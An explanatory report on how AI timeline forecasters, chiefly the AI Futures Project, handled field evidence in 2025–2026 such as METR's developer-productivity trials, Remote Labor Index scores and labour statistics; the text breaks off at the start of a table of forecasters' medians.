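# How AI timeline forecasters responded to evidence of limited real-world impact, 2025–2026

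## What timeline models forecast and where field evidence can enter them

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as writing all of a company's software, running AI research without human help or doing most paid work. Some forecasters name a date from general judgement. Others build a timeline model, which uses explicit assumptions and data to calculate a probability distribution over the date of the milestone. This distribution is usually reported as its median, the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having been reached.

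In 2025, some of the timeline models with shorter forecasts predicted that programming would be automated in 2027 or 2028. Over the next year and a half, researchers published measurements that seemed hard to reconcile with such dates: a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, very low AI scores on suites of paid professional work, and labour statistics that barely changed. These measurements of AI's effect on real work are field evidence, unlike scores on benchmarks, the standardised tests that developers use to compare AI systems. How much field evidence should change a forecast depends on what is being forecast and which of the forecast's inputs the evidence bears on.

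### How forecasters build the models

One method extends a benchmark trend until it crosses a threshold. The most relevant trend here comes from METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals on about 170 software and research tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted the curve p = σ(β(log h − log t)) to the results. Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. They found that h had doubled about every 207 days, or roughly seven months,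 since 2019.

A forecast then needs only a target. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees begin to produce value at about that point. OpenAI's model o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Growing from there to a month takes about six and a half doublings, which at 207 days each would end around the close of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was somewhat later, mid-2029, because they drew their line through all the models they tested and o3 lay above it. With the 143-day doubling time they got from the 2024 models alone, the same calculation ends in late 2027. Neither calculation depends on whether any employer uses the system.

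Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to whether the trend will change and whether automatically scored tasks resemble real work, neither of which this calculation accounts for. The slope also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Fuller models let the growth rate of time horizons change. In the model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, growth slows as chips and money run short and quickens as AI speeds up AI research. The model also assumes that each doubling may come more easily than the one before, because a system that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Very little data bears on this last assumption. In a later post for METR,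 one of the time-horizon paper's main authors pointed out that the parameter governing it can by itself move the project's date for automated coding anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

An older method estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need, using the human brain as the reference point, and forecasts when developers will have that much. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method from forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which had a median of 2050. It then follows the method to models in which AI also automates part of the research, such as GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI.

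The crudest approach extrapolates revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies were earning roughly $20 billion a year, and that figure was growing about 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of such growth would bring it to about $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight, but concedes that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to human-level AI.

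### The milestones

Dates from different models are comparable only if they refer to the same milestone, and the AI Futures Project has changed its headline milestone. In April 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated when a Superhuman Coder (SC) would arrive, meaning a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The project later described this as equivalent to making every coder at the company as good as its best one, speeding each up 30-fold and employing 30 copies of each.

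Since December 2025 the main milestone has been the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defined it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition compares AI alone with people alone, so an AC need not beat engineers who have AI tools. The project describes the Superhuman Coder (SC) as somewhat stronger than AC, so comparing a 2025 date for SC with a 2026 date for AC overstates how much earlier the forecasters came to expect these capabilities.

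A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project uses it as its working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### Coding uplift

The field evidence closest to these milestones is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers:

coding uplift = time without AI ÷ time with AI

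An uplift of 1 means AI has no effect, and an uplift below 1 means it slows work down. Trials seldom report uplift directly. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported S, the percentage change in completion time, which is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI forbidden, minus one. Uplift is 1 ÷ (1 + S). If tasks take half as long with AI, S is −50% and uplift is 2. If they take twice as long, S is +100% and uplift is 0.5.

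METR ran that trial on tools from early 2025 and a second one from August 2025. The results of both trials, including the ends of each confidence interval, convert as follows.

| Group of developers | Change in completion time | Coding uplift | Interval for uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Late 2025, returning from the first trial | 18% shorter | 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
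| Late 2025, newly recruited | 4% shorter | 1 ÷ 0.96 = 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

The signs are easy to misread because METR (2026) wrote of "a speedup of -18%" to mean that tasks took 18% less time. Both late-2025 intervals include 1, so both results are consistent with no effect. METR called the data unreliable and said the estimates probably understated the speedup, because many developers who expected the most from AI would not work without it and stayed out of the trial or held back tasks.

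Coding uplift also speeds up AI research by less than the uplift itself, because researchers do more than write code and because research needs computing power as well as people. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the size of this effect, warning that colleagues there disagree with his assumptions. In the simplest version in Kwa (2026), coding takes up half of a researcher's time before AI arrives, and the researcher's total output is multiplied by the square root of the coding uplift, so eightfold uplift gives 2.83 times the output. To convert this into the overall pace of progress, Kwa used a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who raises the labour factor to the power 0.55 and the computing factor to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, progress becomes 1.77 times as fast. By the same two steps, the 1.22 in the table would speed up AI progress by only about 6%.

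The amount of code merged doesn't measure uplift either. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa noted that some of the increase could be wordier code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

### Where the evidence can act

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) published a forecasting formula based on coding uplift, and it shows what a trial can and cannot change. The formula assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

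Today's uplift is the input that a trial measures directly. If uplift were 1.22, the wait would lengthen from 21 months to about 32, and if it were 1.04, to about 44. At 0.84 the formula gives no date, because doubling a negative excess never makes it positive. A forecaster therefore cannot use the early-2025 slowdown as the current value, only as a record of a period before the growth began or as a reason to doubt the formula.

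Estimating the growth rate of uplift requires at least two comparable measurements, and so far there are none of good quality. METR's two trials differ in tools, pay and who was willing to take part, so METR treats them as very weak evidence of how much uplift changed between them. The alternative is to ask people, and staff surveys at Anthropic imply a doubling time of about three and a half months after the AI Futures Project's correction for one unusually strong model. That would cut the 21 months to 15. But programmers are poor judges of their own speed, and those in the first METR trial wrongly believed that AI had saved them time.

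Raising the uplift required for an Automated Coder from 20 to 32, the median in the project's full model, adds less than four months to the forecast. When the threshold is a time horizon instead, its choice can matter more than everything else. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those differ by ten doublings, or about six years at the long-run rate. Results from paid freelance projects are evidence about this threshold. If systems with long measured horizons still fail ordinary commissions, automation must require a longer horizon than the forecaster assumed.

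The technology writer Ramez Naam pressed the objection further in November 2026 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argued that, according to internal data from OpenAI and Google, the real research tasks AI can handle are far shorter than benchmark extrapolations imply, and that at 80% reliability the task length in OpenAI's data had grown much more slowly since June than those extrapolations predicted. If he is right, the forecasts have the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong required task length, and raising the required length would not fix the error.

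Some models also need an assumption about adoption, meaning how fast firms buy AI and rearrange work around it. Revenue extrapolations make one implicitly. Labour statistics and business surveys provide evidence about this assumption.

The last stage is the forecaster's own judgement. Most modellers publish an all-things-considered forecast, which is the model's output adjusted for whatever they think it misses. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Field evidence can enter at this stage without changing the model's parameters, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace. In the same document, Kokotajlo mentioned private information that pushed him towards earlier dates but did not say what it was.

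### Capability dates and impact dates

The Automated Coder is a capability milestone, reached when one company's AI can do the work of its programmers, whether or not anyone outside the company has changed how they work. Cotra's 2020 report, by contrast, forecast "transformative AI", defined by an effect on the world at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. A period of flat employment figures counts against a forecast that AI will soon reshape the economy, but it is little evidence about when AI could replace programmers at a leading AI company. A trial of programmers bears much more directly on that date.

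METR similarly separates its own measure from job automation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The human times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and a professional who knows the project would be faster. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve other people and standards of success that no program can check. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has since August 2026 made its dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not count against them either.

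A forecaster could use the distinction between capability and impact to dismiss every disappointing statistic. Stating in advance which observations would count as evidence guards against this. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and that growth of twofold or less would be evidence for longer ones. He was therefore treating revenue, a measure of impact, as evidence about when a capability would arrive.

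### How forecasters respond, and when a study gets the credit

A forecaster can respond to field evidence by changing a model parameter, moving the forecast date by judgement, discounting the evidence for a stated reason, or leaving it unaddressed.

A forecaster's response to evidence is easiest to verify when it changes a model parameter. Lifland said he raised his estimate of how fast AI's research judgement improves from 2.1 to 2.3 after a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Forecasters can also move a date by judgement without changing the model, as Lifland did when he shifted to mid-2032. Others discount the evidence, giving it little or no weight because of, say, outdated tools or a biased sample. Their reason matters because later data can support or undermine it. When a forecaster doesn't mention a study, the response is harder to determine, since they may have weighed the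 study and thought it not worth mentioning. A forecaster can also respond in two ways at once. Kokotajlo treated METR's 1.04 as something like a floor for present-day uplift, then set his own median at 2, partly because METR considered its figures biased downwards.

A forecast revised after a study appeared counts as a response to that study only if the forecaster says so, because timing alone does not show influence. In December 2025, five months after METR published its slowdown result, the AI Futures Project pushed back its median forecast for full coding automation by three to five years. It attributed the change mainly to corrections in how it modelled the automation of research, which it said had changed its views more than new empirical evidence had. It cited the METR trial in a footnote, as a reason to distrust people's reports of their own productivity.

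In November 2026 the same group shortened its timelines, citing an estimate by METR. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence behind METR's estimate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce it, and according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the company redacted the most important evidence before publication.

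## The developer trials, freelance-work scores and labour statistics

### METR's 2025 trial

Before July 2025, most studies had found that AI made programmers faster. In laboratory experiments, programmers with AI finished set exercises 21% to 56% faster, and in field studies their output rose by 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues distrusted both kinds of study. One laboratory exercise was to write a basic web server, which is unlike most professional work and resembles much of the code that models train on. The field studies counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review). AI can raise all of these counts without anyone getting more done, for instance if programmers split one change into several.

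Becker and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the tasks before deciding on which ones developers could use AI. They recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 changes to it, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, split up any task that would take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For almost all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI.

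When AI was allowed, the developers could choose their own tools or use no AI at all. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial therefore measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, which should have favoured AI, since developers could avoid it wherever they expected no benefit. METR paid them $150 an hour. They reported their own times, including time spent on corrections that reviewers asked for, so careless work that came back from review increased the reported time.

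Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers, who had a detailed description of the trial and a cash incentive to forecast accurately, predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, which excludes any appreciable average speedup for these developers on these tasks but leaves open whether the slowdown was slight or severe. The times were self-reported, which is a weakness. To check what the developers were doing, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, 29% of the total working time, in steps of about ten seconds. They also examined 20 features of the setting and the design that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed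 and evidence that six did not, and could not reach a conclusion on the other nine.

Many of the factors that contributed to the slowdown are specific to experienced developers working on mature code they know well. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still help in other settings, and that later models might speed up these same developers. Only 44% of participants had used Cursor before, although METR trained them in its basic functions.

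The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured matters at least as much as the slowdown for forecasters who use surveys to estimate how quickly coding uplift is growing. Surveys could still track growth if respondents overestimated by a constant factor, but a single trial cannot show whether the factor is constant.

### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when open-source developers were increasingly using agentic tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task without step-by-step direction. METR (2026) reported the results in February. The trial was larger than the first, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR again assigned each task at random. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller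 and newer.

The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR advised against concluding from these numbers that the returning group had gone from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup in under a year, because of who had taken part and which tasks they had submitted.

More developers than before refused to join because joining meant doing half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks developers refused mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the lower pay probably contributed, but the trial could not separate the two effects.

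The developers who did take part also held tasks back. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. A few such tasks can account for most of the time saved. For example, a developer might have nine one-hour tasks on which AI saves 5% and one task that it cuts from 20 hours to two. Together they take 29 hours without AI and about 10.5 with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial records a saving of 5%.

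Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to say how long the original task had taken. Some did more documentation and testing when they used AI, and others did less.

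Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it was, but one could have the opposite effect. Some developers had begun choosing different tasks because agents were good at them, and saving time on a task they would otherwise have skipped is worth less than saving the same amount on necessary work. METR also noted that the selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates could be.

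Based largely on conversations with participants, METR believed that developers were probably getting more speedup from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. Each alternative design METR considered has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding any, but would bring back the artificial exercises the 2025 trial had avoided. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would drive away still more people and be worse at detecting an effect. Shorter trials with higher pay might reduce refusals, though a developer who would lose 18 hours by working without AI would need a great deal of compensation.

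### The Remote Labor Index

The METR trials measured people working with AI. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, and the data company Scale AI published a test of whether AI could do paid work on its own. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test uses the 240 projects that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality out of 550 collected from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. Each includes the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's finished work, and the time and price. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A minority of long projects raised the average time to 28.9 hours.

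An AI agent receives the brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Three human graders compare it with the freelancer's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass, with no credit for partial success.

The best agent at launch, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. About 46% of the failed projects were amateurish, and about 36% were incomplete, with truncated videos or missing files. Others had corrupt files or inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed between views. The successes were mostly in audio editing, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

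Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval for the automation rate. If the projects are treated as a random sample of such commissions, six passes out of 240 are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 5%. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among graders, but because nearly everything fails, two graders who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time. The low score is not in doubt, because the failures were often glaring. The agreement rate is weaker evidence of how reliably graders judge borderline work, which matters more as scores rise.

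A low automation rate is also compatible with large productivity gains. A half-finished 3D model that no client would accept may still save a professional several hours. The index and the METR trials measure different things, so a forecaster could consistently accept a 2.5% automation rate and a coding uplift of 2. Like the Automated Coder milestone, the index requires AI to work without people. But most of its projects are not software, and none involves working on a large codebase alongside colleagues. The compilers also excluded projects that needed conversations with the client, physical work or months of follow-up.

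### From 2.5% to 41%

Scores later rose. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8% in mid-2026, twice the score of the next model. An earlier version gave 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that graders had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

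Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% in the latest ranking, dated 10 November 2026, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the same figure. The table converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| Date of result | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
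| Before mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

In the November ranking, the leader was well ahead of the other systems. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Fable 5.1 17.9%. A forecaster who looked at the second-best system would see a rapid but much less abrupt rise from mid-2026.

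Part of the increase may come from better testing conditions. At launch, the testers allowed each agent up to $30 of computing per project. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was running each model in its developer's own coding software and also let it operate a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Each project could take up to 24 hours. A second AI agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it. The spending limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which was more expensive and would otherwise have run out of budget on many projects.

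The Center for AI Safety says that the critic improved results, but it has not measured how much of the rise is due to the new set-up. Testing conditions alone are unlikely to explain the rise, because GPT-5.5 had the same critic and desktop and scored 6.3%, although its budget was a third of Fable 5's. A cap of $150 is also not far below the $200 that the median client paid, so an AI that passes a small project has not necessarily done it much more cheaply than the freelancer.

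The Center for AI Safety has since claimed that the score doubles every three months. The figures support this, since the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in a little over a year. The center added that AI might soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. As Welingelichte Kringen pointed out, this is a prediction, and the trend cannot continue because a percentage cannot exceed 100. One more doubling would take the score to about 83%, leaving no room for another. Even a perfect score would not cover the remote work that the compilers left out, such as work that involves talking to clients.

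The Center for AI Safety also found a problem with automated grading that bears on how forecasters use the index. Because human grading is slow and expensive, the researchers built an automated judge and tuned it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how good the newest ones were, rating GPT-5.5 at 17.9% where human graders had given 6.25%, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8% where they had given 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude. Catching this meant opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI agents still do badly.

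Calculating a time horizon assumes that work which takes people longer is harder for AI, as it is in METR's data on software tasks. In the index, however, the researchers found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with project length, because models could finish some digital art or coding in minutes but failed at short jobs such as transcribing music. Without a decline, there is no length at which success falls to 50%, so a model has no time horizon on these projects. A forecaster can still conclude from the failures that a long horizon on software tasks does not carry over to other work, but can't use the index to calculate directly how much longer the horizon would need to be.

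### Why GDPval gave much higher scores

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, at nearly the same time as the Remote Labor Index appeared, and AI scored much higher on it. GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 71% for its own GPT-5.2, while the best agent had recently scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

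Both measures count the share of cases in which AI work is at least as good as a professional's, so the difference in scores comes mainly from the tasks. GDPval's tasks are shorter, averaging about seven hours of expert work, and typically require a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index has more design, video and 3D work, which requires the agent to use specialised software and keep many files consistent. A model that writes well will therefore do much better on GDPval. The grading also differs. GDPval graders choose which of two pieces of work they prefer, while Remote Labor Index graders judge whether a client would accept the AI's version in place of work that a client had already paid for.

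Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both suites and a third, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expected progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. But they noted that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole digital job. A job also requires working out what the task is, finding the relevant information and dealing with the consequences of errors.

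Partial credit also produces high scores. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on their own organisation's regular work, and the best models met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including Fable 5.2, in which none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. When AI meets only two-thirds of the criteria, the employer still needs someone who can do the work to find and fix the rest.

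Pass-or-fail measures can stay near zero while the work improves, then rise abruptly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% on AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work test that awards points against a rubric, up from 61.5% for Fable 5.1. On the pass-or-fail Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. The tests cover different work, so the comparison is loose, but one explanation is that many of Fable 5.1's projects fell just short of what a client would accept. If so, the Index's 2.5% score in October 2025 understated how close AI was to professional quality on some projects, and the later jump overstates how suddenly it improved.

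### Labour statistics

Large-scale replacement of workers by AI should eventually show up in employment data, but broad measures showed little sign of it through 2025. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, published a tracker in October 2025 that used US household survey data to follow the mix of occupations. Its main measure is a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation for the mix to match an earlier one. The Budget Lab found that the mix had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than in the early years of the internet, and that part of the change had begun before ChatGPT appeared. It concluded that there had been no discernible disruption.

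This index would detect a large movement of people from customer service into other work, for example, but not changes within an occupation, such as programmers producing more in the same hours or firms keeping their senior staff but no longer hiring juniors. It also wouldn't register the arrival of an Automated Coder, since the leading AI companies employ too few people to affect the national mix of occupations.

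Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed highly exposed to chatbots, and the survey answers were linked to official records of earnings and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how earnings and hours changed for workers who had adopted chatbots and for those who had not, and found no significant effect in any occupation. Their confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 1%.

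This is a more informative null result than the Yale tracker's, because the sample was large enough to detect small changes. It also came with an explanation, since workers reported saving only about 3% of their time on average and little of that reached their pay. But the surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, so the study covers chatbots and not the agents that programmers adopted in 2025. It also follows people who already had jobs, so it would be poor at detecting firms' decisions not to hire.

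Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford looked for that effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, which separate workers by age and occupation in much finer detail than a household survey can. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. In their August 2026 update, they again found no widespread displacement, but estimated that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

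The null results and the Stanford finding can both be right. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them is less than 0.4% of total employment, which a broad index could easily miss. However, the Stanford data cannot establish that AI caused the gap. Comparing workers within the same firm accounts for explanations such as a bad year for one employer, but not for every change that specifically affected junior staff in exposed occupations. Programming is one of those occupations, and software firms hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic.

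The Remote Labor Index takes its projects from Upwork, which suggests looking for effects first in freelance work. In *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from the view that AI creates work for freelancers, and the larger budgets do not show how many other projects clients stopped posting.

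Official figures can be just as hard to interpret. Welingelichte Kringen reported that the number of self-employed people without staff in the Netherlands fell by 62,000 in a year to 1.2 million, mainly because the authorities had tightened checks on employers who disguise employees as contractors. Among young people in creative and language occupations, the number fell from 13,000 to 11,000. The Dutch statistics office has not said whether AI played a part.

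## The AI Futures Project in 2025: later dates and a rebuilt model

METR's first trial is the only field evidence that members of the AI Futures Project named in 2025 as a reason for moving their dates later. In the same months they found errors in their timeline model and then replaced it. The project's records make it possible to separate the trial's effect on the dates from the effect of those corrections, but only in part.

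### The April 2025 model

Eli Lifland and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic forecast the arrival of the Superhuman Coder in two ways for AI 2027. The simpler way extended METR's time-horizon trend, starting from METR's 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland's median target was a horizon of 20,000 hours, or ten years of working time, a little over 16 doublings away. At a constant pace, those doublings would take about six years and end in 2031. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, in which case 16 doublings would take about three years.

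Lifland had already allowed for the gap between benchmarks and real work when he set his target. He thought a six-month horizon would be enough if the tasks were a fair sample of what engineers do and the human times came from the best people with strong incentives. For METR's actual tasks and timings, he required ten years, which is 20 times longer and adds about 19 months to the forecast at a constant pace of progress.

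Lifland placed more weight on the other calculation, which began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best people on it, then added time for each thing that real engineering requires and RE-Bench does not. For work in codebases of up to 500,000 lines, Lifland and Jurkovic each added three months, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added 11. For vague instructions without ready-made tests, Lifland added six months, Jurkovic three and FutureSearch about 18. Lifland explained that he and others had repeatedly seen benchmark progress lead to less real-world impact than they expected. The April model therefore already included, as a guess of a few months, the kind of difficulty that METR's developers would later meet in projects averaging over a million lines.

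| Forecaster | Time-horizon calculation | RE-Bench calculation | All-things-considered forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

These are median dates for the Superhuman Coder. Kokotajlo's was 2028.

Both calculations also assumed that AI would speed up AI research. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and Lifland roughly agreed, though neither had a measurement to base this on. Lifland thought that a Superhuman Coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, Jurkovic 5.5 times, and the model interpolated between the earlier and later speeds. Lifland recalled in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, that AI in the scenario itself was making software progress 1.5 times as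 fast by early 2026.

### Corrections made before the trial

METR collected the trial's data between February and June 2025 and published the result in July. Lifland had already lengthened the model's dates in an update dated 7 May, making changes that a reader, Peter Johnson, had suggested or inspired. The largest change concerned diminishing returns to research.

Suppose that AI permanently doubles the amount of research a company gets done. In the April model, this doubled the growth rate of software efficiency for good. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The equation that the project adopted later in the year makes the difference plain:

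dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

Here S is software efficiency, R is research effort and β sets how quickly improvements get harder. It follows that S^β grows in proportion to accumulated research effort. If effort is growing steadily and AI doubles it, S^β eventually becomes twice what it would have been, so software efficiency ends up 2^(1/β) times higher and its growth rate gradually returns to what it was. The extra effort therefore produces a large one-time gain, whereas in the April model it permanently accelerated progress.

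Correcting this added 13 months to the time-horizon calculation and 8 months to the one based on RE-Bench. With the smaller changes included, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the time-horizon calculation and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the RE-Bench one. He described his timelines as noticeably but not greatly longer.

In June, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Two of its objections are relevant to how field evidence could have changed the forecast. First, on the accelerating branch of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months and the horizon becomes infinite within that time whatever its present length, so evidence that automation needs a much longer horizon could hardly delay the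 date. Second, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data about equally well, and one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

The other objection was to the assumed speed-up of research. titotal ran the formula backwards from 2025 and found that it implied progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic, one of the model's authors, put AI's contribution over that period at 3% to 30%. By that estimate, the model overstated AI's help to researchers, even without evidence from timing programmers.

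Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and conceded several points, including that a graph they had circulated did not represent typical runs of the model, but they rejected the critique's main conclusion. They agreed that more empirical testing would be welcome but thought it infeasible for a model that included everything relevant, and they defended using judgement where data were missing. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median. Lifland later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes plausibly would.

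### The trial in the forecasters' own records

When METR published its slowdown finding, Kokotajlo called the work very important and wrote that it had "lengthened my timelines somewhat, for obvious reasons", but he didn't say by how much.

The following January, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gave more detail, including a history of both men's median forecasts for AGI, by which they mean TED-AI.

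| Date | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
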